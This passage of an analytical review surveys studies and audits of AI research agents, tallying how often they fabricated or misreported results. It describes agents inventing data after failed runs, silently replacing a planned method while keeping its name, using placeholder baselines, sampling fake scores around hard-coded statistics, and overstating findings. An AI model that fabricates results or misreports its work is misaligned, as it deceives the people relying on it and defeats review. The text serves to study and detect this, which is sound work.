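Qiu and colleagues say agents resorted to these curves when the simulation failed. They add that agents on this task often built matrices too large for the available memory or wrote loops too slow for the time limit, so this case probably began with an unfinished run. But they don't include a log of it, so readers can't check what failed or when the agent wrote the curves, as they can for Run 101.

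In another of the benchmark's condensed-matter tasks, the agent left out one factor in a formula, and an entire array of results turned into "not a number" values. That error would be obvious to anyone who opened the file, whereas a smooth decay curve could be mistaken for a real physical result.

A full set of files is weak evidence that the data in them is accurate. The best agent, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 92% for following the task's instructions but 21% for the accuracy of its data. Ordinary coding errors also contribute to that gap, though. Qiu and colleagues don't report how many runs contained invented data; they say only that it happened in "several tasks."

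### A method cut down to fit the time limit

The agents in both benchmarks stopped at code and data. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes a system, built at the research group Lossfunk, that was meant to produce a finished paper. Six agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro developed ideas, planned experiments, evaluated the output and outlined papers. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text. Three of the four ideas the researchers tried failed before the writing began.

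One of the three was about agents that learn by trial and error. The plan was to train a world model, which predicts how an environment will respond to an action, together with a tree search, which uses those predictions to compare sequences of actions. Claude Code wrote a search that handled one situation at a time, but the training loop it wrote fed the search whole batches. After an hour the program had completed less than 1% of its training steps, and it kept running into the cloud service's time limits.

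Claude Code dropped the tree search, which was half of the idea, rather than look for a way to work within those limits. It rewrote the training script around an actor-critic method, a standard technique in which one network chooses actions and another rates them. In its log, it described this as a new strategy that preserved the joint training and was vastly more efficient. The first AI Scientist's retry loop makes this kind of shrinking likely, and this log shows it happening in another system. The smaller experiment produced results that still carried the name of the original method.

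Another agent in the system, the output evaluation agent, caught the change. It reported that the name was a misnomer and that the paper trail should document the change of method openly. It also mentioned how the training script had evolved, so it evidently had access to that history. It judged the experiment uninformative because the new method and the baseline both got a perfect score in a very simple test environment. Trehan and Chopra add that the test used only one seed. The project ended there, so no draft presented the simpler method as a tree search.

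In a second failed idea, Claude Code accidentally used placeholder data when it had to rebuild an existing method as the baseline. Its version passed rewards of zero to the learning algorithm instead of the real ones, so part of the network had nothing to learn from. The report from the experiment stage still claimed that the hypothesis held because the new method matched the baseline, although that baseline was performing 95% below its established level. The evaluation agent rejected this experiment too.

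In the third failure, the model recorded what it had done more honestly. On two separate attempts at an experiment with the card game Hanabi, it wrote a reduced program and described it in a note in the code file, once as a skeleton and once as a short prototype. The notes are a disclosure of sorts, but a writing model that works from result files would never see them.

Only the fourth idea became a paper. It tested whether inconsistent answers from a chatbot can reveal a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the chatbot into harmful replies. The test mostly required analysing the outputs of existing models, so Claude Code could get past the technical problems without abandoning the method. Some outputs were still degenerate, and some results were not statistically significant. The automated evaluation didn't flag the degenerate outputs, and the researchers had to step in.

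The first drafts emphasised the positive findings and played down these problems. Across the project, Claude Code's drafts also tended to call the work the first of its kind. Trehan and Chopra corrected the paper in two rounds of editing with Claude Code, the second meant to tone down its claims. The final version reports that the detection method fails. Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the paper, which also passed the organisers' code audit.

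People caught the overstatement in the one paper that was written, while an agent caught the substituted method in a project that never reached a draft. Trehan and Chopra don't describe any draft as presenting an unfinished run as finished, but they identify a way it could happen. They trace some of the false reports of success to an evaluation step that relied on summaries from the experiment stage and didn't examine the raw logs.

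Their paper is also the only one in these records. The agents in *DeltaML-Bench* submitted code for a scoring script to run, and those in *PRBench* submitted code, data files and a written analysis. Run 101 ended with a false claim in a message. The invented numbers would have been ready to use, but somebody would still have had to write the claim up in a paper, as an agent did with simulated results in a case from another benchmark, MLR-Bench.

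### A count from coding tasks

Unlike the case studies, *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a rate, though for a different kind of work. It studies trajectories from Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks in which automatic tests check the final state of the machine. Seven language models worked on the tasks through three agent programs. Of the 1,794 trajectories in the final sample, 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people independently checked every failed trajectory and settled the final labels.

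The study found fabricated success, defined as claiming results or completion with fake evidence, in 26% of the failed trajectories, or about 308. An agent that merely overlooks an error and declares itself finished should not count. The 308 are about 17% of all trajectories, including successful ones. In 15% of failed trajectories, fabrication was the agent's main activity once the attempt was beyond saving. In another 18%, the agent gave up at around that point, and in most of the rest it kept repairing the wrong thing, repeating itself or running checks that could no longer help.

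Zhao and colleagues found that 84% of the fabrication began at or after the step where annotators judged that the attempt had become unrecoverable. They conclude that agents fabricate in response to failure and that fabrication does not cause it. The order of events in Run 101 fits this, but the 84% figure depends partly on how they define that step. The annotators placed it in hindsight, at the point after which the agent made no successful correction, and an agent that has started to fake evidence has usually stopped correcting anything. The start of fabrication would therefore also coincide with that step if the agent stopped making repairs because it had decided to fake success.

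The 26% is not a rate for crashed or timed-out experiments. Most of the failed attempts went wrong because the agent acted on a false assumption, neglected a requirement or lacked some knowledge. External obstacles in the environment accounted for only 8.8%. Zhao and colleagues also excluded the attempts most like an unfinished run. There were 1,197 of these, which ended abnormally or never completed, mostly because of problems with the test infrastructure. They then kept only 89 of the 240 tasks so that they could compare all the systems on the same ones. A command could still time out during an attempt they kept, but they give no separate fabrication rate for attempts where this happened.

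The study does offer evidence on the narrower question of whether the agents had any warning. Visible error signals appeared in 72% of the failed trajectories and 74% of the successful ones. The agent responded to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful trajectories, but in only 37% of the failed ones. Lack of information about errors is therefore unlikely to explain most of these failures. This is consistent with Run 101, where the agent had all the error messages it needed.

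### What case records can and can't establish

A detailed log can show the order of events. In Run 101, the agent made real attempts for more than four hours before it invented data, so it probably didn't plan to cheat from the start. The order also shows the last point at which an honest report was possible, which was just after the import test. A final data file or a finished paper can't show either.

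Logs also preserve the reasons an agent gave at the time. In Run 101 the agent wrote that PyTorch was hanging and that its solution still had to meet the requirements. In the tree search project, Claude Code cited efficiency. These statements show how the agent described the situation when it changed course, but they are generated text and may not identify what caused the change. Moukpe and colleagues similarly note that the gaming came after failures and elapsed time, but that this order doesn't establish that frustration or time pressure caused it. Determining the cause requires experiments that vary the conditions.

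Case records can't show how common the behaviour is. Researchers pick cases that illustrate a problem, so they are less likely to include an agent that meets a hanging import and reports that it has no result. To calculate a rate, they would have to collect all the runs that failed to finish, including those the agent reported honestly, and count how many it presented as complete, which none of these four studies did. A rate from their trajectories would also be specific to the models they tested, which date from 2025 and early 2026, and could be higher or lower for the models that have since replaced them.

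## Audits of papers from purpose-built research pipelines

An audit checks the claims in a set of finished papers against the code, the logs or a fresh run. Unlike case records, it gives a rate, but that rate depends on what the auditors decided to count.

Four audits cover papers from pipelines built to do research from start to finish. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran the first AI Scientist on a small problem of their own and inspected its output. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested a simple pipeline and AI Scientist-v2 on the same ten research topics. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) compared five systems, including their own. Tang and colleagues organised a volunteer review of the papers from their system FARS.

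| Audit | Who ran it | Sample | Main count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues | University researchers with no part in the system | 12 ideas, 7 papers | Wrong or hallucinated numbers in 4 of 7 papers |
| Chen and colleagues | University researchers, who built the pipeline around Anthropic's Claude Code | 10 tasks | Synthetic or placeholder data behind the results of 8 of 10 tasks |
| Meng and colleagues | Google researchers, who developed one of the five systems | 75 papers | Reported score not reproduced in 18 of the 60 papers tested for it |
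| Tang and colleagues | The company that developed the system, with volunteer reviewers | 140 papers, 282 reviews | Fabricated results mentioned in 21 of 282 reviews |

Each of these counts includes, or could include, some papers where a run crashed or never started, but combines them with papers that have other errors, so none of the counts measures unfinished runs alone.

### When failed experiments never become papers

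Beel and colleagues gave the first AI Scientist a short script that trains a film recommender on a public set of ratings, and asked it for ways to cut the energy recommenders use. The system, which used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, proposed ten ideas, and the researchers added two.

Five of the twelve ideas never ran because Aider, the system's coding assistant, couldn't fix the errors in its own code. It often cycled through flawed versions of the same program. The system wrote papers for the other seven ideas, at a cost of about $6 each. When none of the code for an idea works, the system drops the idea and writes no paper, a point the developers' own descriptions leave open.

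That is the right thing to do with a failed experiment, but four of the seven papers contained incorrect or hallucinated numbers. The errors affected both performance figures and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate).

In one experiment, a faulty result got past a block of this kind. The experiment tested e-fold cross-validation, one of the seed ideas. Ordinary cross-validation splits the data into k parts and trains a model k times, each time holding back a different part for testing. The e-fold version tries to save energy by using fewer parts, e, with the number chosen during the run. The plan was to test e at 2, 3, 4 and 5, but the system's code kept e at 2. The system also failed to rerun ordinary cross-validation as a baseline. In the results, e-fold cross-validation appeared to outperform the ordinary kind. Beel and colleagues call this impossible because the e-fold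 method can save energy but can't improve performance.

This run counts as unfinished here because three of the four planned conditions were missing. The program still finished without crashing and produced a number, which is all the system requires before it starts writing the paper.

Errors can also enter after the block, at the writing stage, where a model can misstate the learning rate even if every run finished. Other claims were too strong for their evidence. One paper described its algorithm as energy-efficient because training time had fallen from 116 to 115 seconds, although memory use had risen. The papers gave no confidence intervals or p-values, so readers could not judge whether the one-second difference was more than noise.

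Blocking failed experiments had some benefit, because it stopped five papers that would have had no results to report. Nobody ran the same system without the block, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The system's built-in reviewer reads only the finished paper. It recommended rejecting all seven papers, often for sensible reasons such as the use of a single small dataset, but it missed the flawed results.

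Four out of seven also comes from a very small sample. The seven papers shared one template, one dataset and one research area, so they weren't a random draw from everything the system might write. Even if they had been, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 18% to 90%. Beel and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They don't separate the four papers into those with invented numbers, those with misattributed numbers and those that drew on unfinished runs. The e-fold experiment is the only clear case of missing conditions they describe, and they don't say whether its paper is one of the four.

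### Simulated results in place of a failed run

A pipeline without such a block can write a paper about an experiment that never worked. Chen and colleagues traced one case from the log to the manuscript.

The benchmark has 201 research topics taken from workshops at large machine learning conferences. Running experiments on all of them would have been expensive, so the researchers chose ten by hand, mostly on the trustworthiness of AI. Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, received a research proposal for each topic and a server with four graphics cards. It wrote the code, ran the experiments and summarised the results, and another model turned these into a paper. Two language models then judged the work in an artifact-aware review, meaning they could read the code and the execution logs. Two human experts also reviewed each paper.

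In the traced case, the human reviewer rejected the results because the R² scores were unrealistic, and the automated judge rejected them after finding the problem in the code. (R² measures how much of the variation in the data a model accounts for, with 1 as a perfect fit.) Chen and colleagues then went through the execution logs and found that Claude Code had failed to run the experiment and had generated simulated results instead. Unlike in Run 101 and the physics tasks, the invented numbers reached a paper.

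The prompt given to Claude Code banned synthetic results and fake data, under a heading that marked the ban as important. But it also required a script that ran without any errors, comparisons with every baseline, training curves and figure files that weren't empty. The agent was to write its summary after all experiments had been "successfully completed". It could use part of a dataset that was too large, but the prompt had no instruction for an experiment that couldn't be completed at all, so an agent in that position couldn't meet every requirement. Chen and colleagues suspect that Claude Code prioritizes output that looks complete over output that is correct. That fits the case, but they didn't test it.

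According to the automated judge, the results in eight of the ten tasks were based on synthetic or placeholder data. Chen and colleagues write that the problem often arises after runtime errors or unresolved dependencies, but they don't say how many of the eight began with a failed run. Some agents may have used simulated data from the start because the real data was hard to obtain. Testing a method on simulated data gives a real result if the paper is open about the data, although it would have broken this benchmark's rules.

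So at least one of the eight tasks had a failed run, and possibly all eight did. The total number of tasks with unfinished runs could be more than eight, because a project that used real data but lost two of its five seeds wouldn't be counted among them.

The human reviewers mostly worked from the text of the papers, and the judge, which had access to the code, found more cases. The reviewers tended to catch results that were implausible on their face. One pointed out that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65.

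### How AI Scientist-v2 did on the same topics

Chen and colleagues also ran AI Scientist-v2 once on each of the ten topics. It used OpenAI's o4-mini throughout. The pipeline built for the benchmark used o4-mini for the ideas and the writing but kept Claude Code for the experiments.

The automated judges gave the two systems similar overall scores on average, 4.25 out of 10 for v2 and 3.95 for the benchmark's pipeline. But on the soundness of the research, they ranked the systems in opposite orders after reading the same papers. The Gemini judge gave v2 a 5.0 and the other pipeline a 2.0, while the Claude judge gave them 2.4 and 5.6. This disagreement is a reason for caution about the eight out of ten, which also comes from automated judges.

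The count of false content is more reliable because people checked it. Language models first flagged passages under four headings, and human annotators then examined the evidence for each flag. One heading, faked experimental results, covered fabricated outcomes and experiments that nobody performed. More than half of the papers from each pipeline had such results, and nearly all of v2's did. The same was true of methods that the paper described but the code didn't implement. The annotators only examined what the models had flagged, so they may have missed cases.

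Different models wrote the experiment code for the two designs, so either the model or the design could explain the gap. The heading also combines invented numbers with experiments that never took place, without a separate count for runs that crashed or timed out. Chen and colleagues don't report matching each faked result to the statuses that v2 stores for its attempts, which would show how often a crash came first. They suggest that some ideas were infeasible with the resources available, which would make failed runs likely, but this is a guess.

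### Fabricated results in the FARS papers

The reviewers of the FARS papers reported fabrication much less often. Tang and colleagues selected 88 volunteers from 583 applicants, and 55 of them submitted reviews. The organisers removed two invalid reviews, which left 282 reviews of 140 papers. The other 26 FARS papers received no review. Reviewers could open each paper's code, logs and raw output, and the instructions required them to check its claims against these.

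Reviewers reported fabricated results in 21 of the 282 reviews (7.4%), and in 16 of those 21 they also recorded a formal integrity violation. Because a paper could have up to three reviews, the 21 reviews concern between 7 and 21 papers, or 5% to 15% of the papers reviewed. The 16 reviews with a violation concern between 6 and 16 papers. Tang and colleagues don't give the exact number of papers, or how many of the 55 reviewers wrote these reviews. The violation might concern something other than the fabricated results, such as a made-up citation, because the 16 reviews are counted only on the basis that they contain both.

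The review form listed eight kinds of integrity failure but had no category specifically for unfinished runs. One category, "fabricated or unverifiable results", could include real numbers whose logs were missing as well as invented ones. The organisers then had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the free text of the reviews and sort the complaints into the eight categories.

A reviewer could have described two missing seeds in several ways. If the paper had left out runs that went badly, the complaint would probably count as a problem of experimental design, a category that appears in 64 reviews and explicitly includes suppressed unfavourable runs. If the number of seeds was five in the abstract but three in a table, the complaint would probably count as an internal inconsistency, which appears in 37. The count of 21 reviews could therefore overstate or understate the number of papers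 with unfinished runs.

The FARS figure may be so far below eight in ten partly because the system is newer and treats a negative result as a legitimate paper, which removes one reason to invent a positive one. The counting also differed. The MLR-Bench judges counted any synthetic data they found behind a result, while the FARS figure depends on a volunteer finding a fabrication and writing it down. The organisers asked each volunteer to take on roughly five to ten papers, and tracing every table to its log would take a long time. The topics, models and definitions differed too. Given all these differences, the two figures can't show how much of the gap is real improvement.

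### Running the submitted code again

Meng and colleagues used a more mechanical test, based on five optimisation problems from computer systems research, such as scheduling database transactions or reducing the cost of sending data between clouds. Each problem comes with an evaluator, a fixed program that scores a proposed solution. Five research systems, all running Gemini 3.1 Pro, each wrote three papers on every problem, 75 in total.

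For the score check, the auditors extracted the main score from each paper, ran the submitted code on the official evaluator and compared the two. Because some evaluators involve chance, they ran each one five times and allowed a relative difference of up to

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

where s̄ is the mean of the new scores and σ is their standard deviation. A paper passes if its score is within 1% of the new mean, or within three standard deviations where the evaluator is noisier than that. One problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware, so they left it out, and 12 papers per system remained.

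The other three checks were for code that broke the task's rules, references that don't exist, and method descriptions that don't match the code. The table shows each system's failures.

| System | Score not reproduced | Task rules broken | Nonexistent references | Method doesn't match code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 7 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 10 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 12 of 15 |
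| DeepScientist | 1 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 10 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 3 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 3 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 0 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 1 of 15 |

AI Scientist-v2 is designed to train neural networks, and the auditors had to rewrite many of its prompts before it would work on these problems at all. So they advise against comparing it with the other systems on how well it follows task rules or how closely its code matches its stated method.

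The score check is the most relevant to unfinished runs, and one AutoResearchClaw paper resembles such a case. The task was to arrange the columns of a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work, with solutions scored from 0 to 1. The paper reported a score of 1,538,006.69, against 1,537,927.99 for its baseline. The system had computed its own measure and presented it as the official score. The paper is internally consistent, with a defined measure, a controlled comparison and a reasonable conclusion. But when the auditors ran the submitted code on the real evaluator, it crashed without producing a valid solution.

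According to the auditors' breakdown of errors, the code crashed in the audit because the submitted file was a whole experiment programme. It starts eight conditions with three seeds each on several datasets as soon as another program loads it, and it never returned the single solution the evaluator needed. The original experiment may well have run to the end on the system's own machine, so the audit result isn't evidence that it crashed during the research.

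The same caution applies to the rest of this system's papers. Five of its 15 solutions crashed in the audit because they relied on helper files that were missing when the auditors ran the code on its own. The evaluator then returned a fallback score, so the result didn't match the one in the paper. Submitting code that can't run on its own is a fault, but it is different from reporting results from a failed run.

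### What lay behind the mismatches

Meng and colleagues checked the score failures by hand and confirmed 22 errors, including some in papers on the problem they had left out of the main count. They sorted the errors as follows.

| Type of error | Count |
|---|---|
| The paper's value differs from the re-run | 13 |
| The value comes from a different stage of the search | 4 |
| The paper has no usable score | 2 |
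| The paper and the code use different measures | 2 |
| The submitted code timed out or crashed in the audit | 1 |

The single case in the last row, where a reader might expect to find unfinished runs, is the file that tried to run a whole experiment programme. The closest case to an unfinished run is in the row above. It is another AutoResearchClaw paper on the table problem, with a main score of 0.0, which it attributes to "a critical integration failure with the benchmark evaluator framework". The paper is worthless as research, but it accurately reports that the evaluation failed. The audit still counts it as an error.

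All four papers that reported a value from a different stage were written by AI Scientist-v2. Its writing stage receives summaries from every stage of the search, including the ablations, but having more results doesn't guarantee that it uses the right one. In one paper, the program that the system had selected scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, which the auditors traced to an ablation. The auditors describe the writing stage as picking the most favourable score. That doesn't explain all four cases, because one paper reported a lower score than its program had achieved. Both 22.79 and 25.39 came from runs that had produced scores, so a list of crashed runs wouldn't have exposed the error.

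Sometimes the paper's number was genuine and the re-run caused the mismatch. Two AI Scientist-v2 programs tuned their settings in a loop that ran only when a certain environment variable was absent. The audit set that variable, so its re-runs skipped the tuning. One program had scored 26.26 with tuning during the research and scored 22.34 without it. Its paper fails the score check even though the system had obtained the reported score.

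The most suggestive of the 13 differing values are the nine that were within 5% of the score in the paper. Meng and colleagues note that unreported variation between seeds could explain gaps of this size, but that the paper's score was better than the re-run's in all nine cases. If the direction were due to chance, all nine would favor the paper about once in 500 times. More likely, the systems reported the best of several attempts. The other attempts may have finished with lower scores, or some may have crashed. The audit doesn't show which, so these results may leave out crashed runs.

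Rerunning the code is also a poor way to find missing repetitions. Suppose a paper claims an average over five seeds when only three finished. If the method is stable, a new run will give nearly the same average and the paper will pass, because the check only tests whether the code can produce that average, not how many times the system originally ran it.

Before they began counting, the auditors also restarted systems that had failed because of a service timeout, a usage limit or an error in typesetting the paper, allowing up to three attempts in all. Sixteen of the 75 papers needed at least one restart. The auditors never restarted a system to improve its score. The restart rule makes the comparison fairer, but it removes some of the interruptions an ordinary user would meet, along with whatever the system might have written after them.

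### Developers as auditors

Two of the four audits come from organisations with a stake in the outcome. ScientistOne came first or tied for first on every check in an audit designed by its own developers, who built the system to meet the standard that the audit measures. Its lead is what one would expect if the design works, but it is weaker evidence that the papers would hold up under checks the developers hadn't planned for.

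People reviewed every failure that the automated audit flagged for scores, task rules and references, which protects the other systems from false alarms. Nobody searched systematically for failures that the audit had missed, but Meng and colleagues disclose one in their own system, ScientistOne. AI-Researcher's one violation of the task rules was code that shuffled values between columns to inflate the score. A ScientistOne paper did the same, but only one of five automated votes flagged it. That was below the voting threshold, so ScientistOne is listed with zero violations of the task rules. A DeepScientist paper with two votes wasn't counted either.

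Analemma, the company behind FARS, recruited the volunteers and wrote the review standard, and the reviewers chose which papers to take. The published list of reviewers includes two of the system's developers. However, the company released all but six of the reviews, even though the average rating was only 3.17 out of 10 and no reviewer gave a paper more than 6.

The university audits avoid this conflict but have other weaknesses. Beel and colleagues had a third-year undergraduate set up and run the AI Scientist, and they think a more experienced user would have had an easier time. Chen and colleagues kept their pipeline simple in order to compare models, so a high failure rate there may be weak evidence about more carefully engineered pipelines.

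The outcome of a review can depend on the reviewer, even with full access to the artifacts. Tang and colleagues present one FARS paper, on choosing layers in a language model, as representative of the better output. Its three reviewers had access to the same code and logs. They rated it 6, 6 and 4, and one raised integrity concerns about the artifacts. Of the 140 papers in the review, 45 had only one reviewer.

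## Audits of papers written by general-purpose coding agents

A general-purpose coding agent such as Claude Code can take a project from idea to paper without a purpose-built pipeline. It runs the experiments and writes the paper in the same folder, which holds its code, logs and results, so unlike a pipeline's writing stage, it can open the log of any crashed run.

Two audits from 2026 cover papers written by general-purpose coding agents. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined 117 papers in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* Lee and colleagues graded 135. The earlier example of a checker that reported 41 of 41 runs complete comes from their benchmark.

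### Three reviews of each paper

Zhang and colleagues built ResearchArena, a light set of instructions for three agents: Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, Codex with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code with Moonshot AI's K2.5. Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, such as compiler optimization and computer vision. The agents chose their own ideas, planned and ran the experiments, and wrote the papers, with a round of self-review at each stage. Eight areas needed a GPU, and five needed only CPUs.

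Every paper then went through three reviews. The first was a paper-only review by the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated system that scores manuscripts on the 0 to 10 scale of the machine learning conference ICLR. In the second, an artifact-aware review, all three agents reviewed every paper with read-only access to its workspace. Guidelines required them to compare every number in the tables with the result files and to check that the logs showed real training.

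Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper along with its artifacts and the earlier reviews. They focused on integrity because checking a number against the result file is easier than judging novelty. The percentages for mismatches and weak experiments come from this human inspection, though the inspectors had already seen what the automated reviewers flagged.

### What the inspectors found

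| Finding | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results and settings both differ from the artifacts | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Only the results differ | 15% | 5% | 10% |
| Only the settings differ | 26% | 3% | 13% |
| Execution departs from the plan | 17.9% | 20.5% | 33.3% |
| Experiments are underpowered | 25.6% | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Planned experiments per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |

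The paper presents the figures in the first row as the rates of mismatch between paper and artifacts, which understates the problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, a web page by Zhang, Wang and colleagues that accompanies the paper, lists the next two rows separately. Adding all three rows gives some mismatch in 28 of Claude Code's 39 papers, 5 of Codex's and all 39 of Kimi Code's. Kimi Code had reviewed its own experiments before writing, and the score it gave itself rose in 91% of the revision rounds.

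A results mismatch is a reported number that differs from the result files, logs or output. A settings mismatch is a component that the paper describes but the code lacks, or a hyperparameter that differs from the configuration. A claim of five seeds when only three ran could count as either. A score left over from an earlier run might fit neither definition, because it would match the result file.

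The row on plans is the most relevant to unfinished runs. It counts papers whose experiments did not match the plan or the manuscript, for instance because the agent never ran a planned ablation or left a planned baseline out of the code. (The paper's introduction gives Kimi Code's figure as 72%, but that is its share of papers with fake references.) A paper that disclosed the missing work would still be counted.

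Zhang and colleagues don't report how often missing work and false reporting occurred in the same paper, but the Codex figures give a partial answer. Eight Codex papers departed from their plans and only five had any mismatch with their artifacts, so at least three had missing or changed experiments without any misreporting that the inspectors found. All 13 Kimi Code papers that departed from their plans also misreported something, though not necessarily the missing experiment.

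A study is underpowered if, for example, it uses one small dataset, one model size or one seed when the question needs more. This is as much a weakness in a finished study as in an unfinished one. The instructions may have encouraged it, since the planning guideline asks for a fixed random seed and its checklist has no item for repeats. Codex often described its studies as pilots, so readers of those papers at least know how little it tested. One title includes the phrase "A 12-Item Executable Pilot".

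### Large plans and little time

Kimi Code planned the most experiments but took the least time, averaging 4.1 hours per paper, compared with 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code. This works out to about 19 minutes per planned experiment for Kimi Code and more than 70 for each of the others. Zhang and colleagues note that Kimi Code didn't use its full computing budget. Its missing experiments therefore seem more likely to result from the agent stopping early than from runs reaching a time limit. Fabrication could also explain the short times, since inventing a result takes almost no time.

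The agents were told to carry out every step of the plan. If a missing library or a lack of memory made a step impossible, they were to write the reason in a file named SKIPPED.md and move on. They were not allowed to drop experiments just because a first test looked slow.

This gives an agent an honest way to handle a failure, but the guideline for writing the paper never mentions the file. It instructs the agent to build on the proposal, which was written before the experiments, and to match every number to the results. The result file template has entries for the mean, standard deviation, settings and run time, but none for the number of planned seeds or how the run ended, so an agent can follow it exactly and still leave out that two seeds crashed.

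The reviewers' guideline has a similar gap. The web page says artifact-aware review helps detect incomplete experiments, but none of the required checks compares the plan with the finished runs. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how many skip notes there were or how many papers disclosed what was in them, which would have measured the problem directly.

### Cases from the two weaker records

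Zhang and colleagues describe six papers in an appendix. One, written by Claude Code, studies how the steps of a compiler interact. The paper claims an evaluation on 87 benchmark programs, but the artifacts support only 20.

In their main text, Zhang and colleagues cite this paper as an example of fabrication "when experiments fail". In the appendix, they use "fail" more loosely, for experiments that don't produce strong enough evidence, and they don't mention a crash or a timeout. The other 67 programs may have crashed, or the agent may never have run them. Either way, the paper presents part of an evaluation as the whole, so it is the closest case in the study to reporting three seeds as five.

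According to Zhang and colleagues, the discrepancy becomes clear once somebody inspects the code and outputs. The artifact-aware reviewers still gave the paper an average score of 5.33, above the average for Claude Code's papers. Because reviewers could give only even scores, at least one of the three must have given it 6 or more, which the guidelines reserve for papers worth revising. The guidelines also call for automatic rejection when the logs contradict the reported numbers.

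A Kimi Code paper on adapting image models contains plainer fabrication. The agent hard-coded the benchmark statistics and generated a score for each supposed run by sampling around them, which gave the scores a believable spread. The published results closely match these constants. The agent in Run 101 used a similar method, drawing its target values from around the published error. For some of the Kimi Code paper's analyses, such as how much the model forgets, the workspace contains neither code nor logs.

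The main text also cites a Kimi Code paper on processor scheduling as an example of baselines that the agent never ran. The appendix entry for that paper instead describes bugs in the code that classifies tasks, and results and settings that don't match the artifacts. This is good evidence of a mismatch between method and code, but it doesn't document a missing baseline. Another entry does, for a Claude Code paper about data cleaning that neither cites nor compares against a closely related method, but this is a gap in the design because no run of that method was ever planned.

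### Lower scores and incomplete GPU runs

In the paper-only review, Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45. The same automated reviewer gave a sample of human submissions to ICLR 2025 an average of 5.42, weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. In the artifact-aware review, Claude Code's average fell by 0.85 points, Codex's by 0.42 and Kimi Code's by 0.86. No paper averaged more than 6, and the guidelines set the acceptance threshold at 8.

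Access to the artifacts probably explains part of the fall, but the reviewers also changed. Across all the papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.9, Claude Code 3.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. If Kimi Code had been the only artifact-aware reviewer, the average would have gone up. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test in which the same three agents also reviewed the manuscripts without the artifacts, which would have isolated the artifacts' effect.

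The difference between GPU topics and other topics is more informative, because the same reviewers judged both. Every agent's scores fell further on GPU topics. Codex's fell by 0.66 points on GPU topics and 0.02 on the others. Zhang and colleagues suggest that papers in GPU fields look more polished, while GPU software faults, memory limits and unstable training lead to "more incomplete runs and mismatched results".

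This is their most direct remark about unfinished runs, and they give no count to support it. However, the inspectors found that experiments departed from the plan slightly less often in GPU papers (22.2%) than in the others (26.7%). That comparison can miss crashes, because a training run that crashes halfway can still leave a score where the plan called for one. GPU experiments may well crash more often, but the study doesn't establish that these crashes led to false reports.

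To test whether better hardware would help, Zhang and colleagues also had Codex redo all eight GPU topics under a matched budget on Nvidia's H100, a faster chip with 80 gigabytes of memory instead of 48. The average score in the artifact-aware review dropped from 4.50 to 4.26, and they conclude that computing power is not the bottleneck.

The rerun is weak evidence about unfinished runs. Codex had departed from its plan in only three of its 24 GPU papers, so it had few missing experiments to recover. Kimi Code had departed from its plan in eight, but it wasn't included in the rerun. The review score also covers novelty and clarity, which a faster chip can't improve. Comparing how many planned runs finished on each chip would have given stronger evidence.

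### Open problems without a deadline

The agents in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues had no time limit. Ten scientists with current or past ties to US national laboratories proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to existing papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Each of nine agents received the original paper with its code and data, and had to submit a new paper with code and execution logs. For six of the follow-ups, the agents had eight H200 GPUs.

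Lee and colleagues graded each submission with two rubrics, which are lists of specific questions. One covers integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper trace back to the logs. The other covers the required files and the scientific standard that the scientist had set. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics and the task descriptions, and the scientists then made 112 edits. The agents could read all the conditions in advance, so a hidden rule can't explain a failure.

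In early experiments, agents often ended their sessions before the submission was complete. Lee and colleagues therefore restarted an agent in the same workspace whenever it stopped and had it assess the state of its work. They did this up to five times, stopping sooner if the agent judged its submission complete.

An imposed deadline therefore can't explain the failures in this benchmark, and a single premature exit probably doesn't either. The loop still relied on the agent to judge whether it had finished. Agents could also set their own limits. In one published log, the agent gave a script just under 12 hours to wait for its last runs. Individual jobs could still crash or run out of memory.

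Taking more time also wasn't associated with better integrity. When different agents worked on the same problem, the slower ones tended to pass fewer of the integrity questions (rank correlation −0.31, where −1 would mean that the slower agent always did worse). When Lee and colleagues compared one agent's longer and shorter projects, the correlation was practically zero (−0.02). The slow agents were mostly the weak ones, so these figures don't show what extra time would do for any particular agent.

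### False claims of completed work

No submission met all the conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity rubric. The table gives counts out of 15 submissions per model. The last three columns overlap because a submission can have several faults.

| Model | Passed integrity | False claims of completed work | Numbers contradict the records | Paper and code differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
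| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 9 | 13 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 12 | 14 | 14 |
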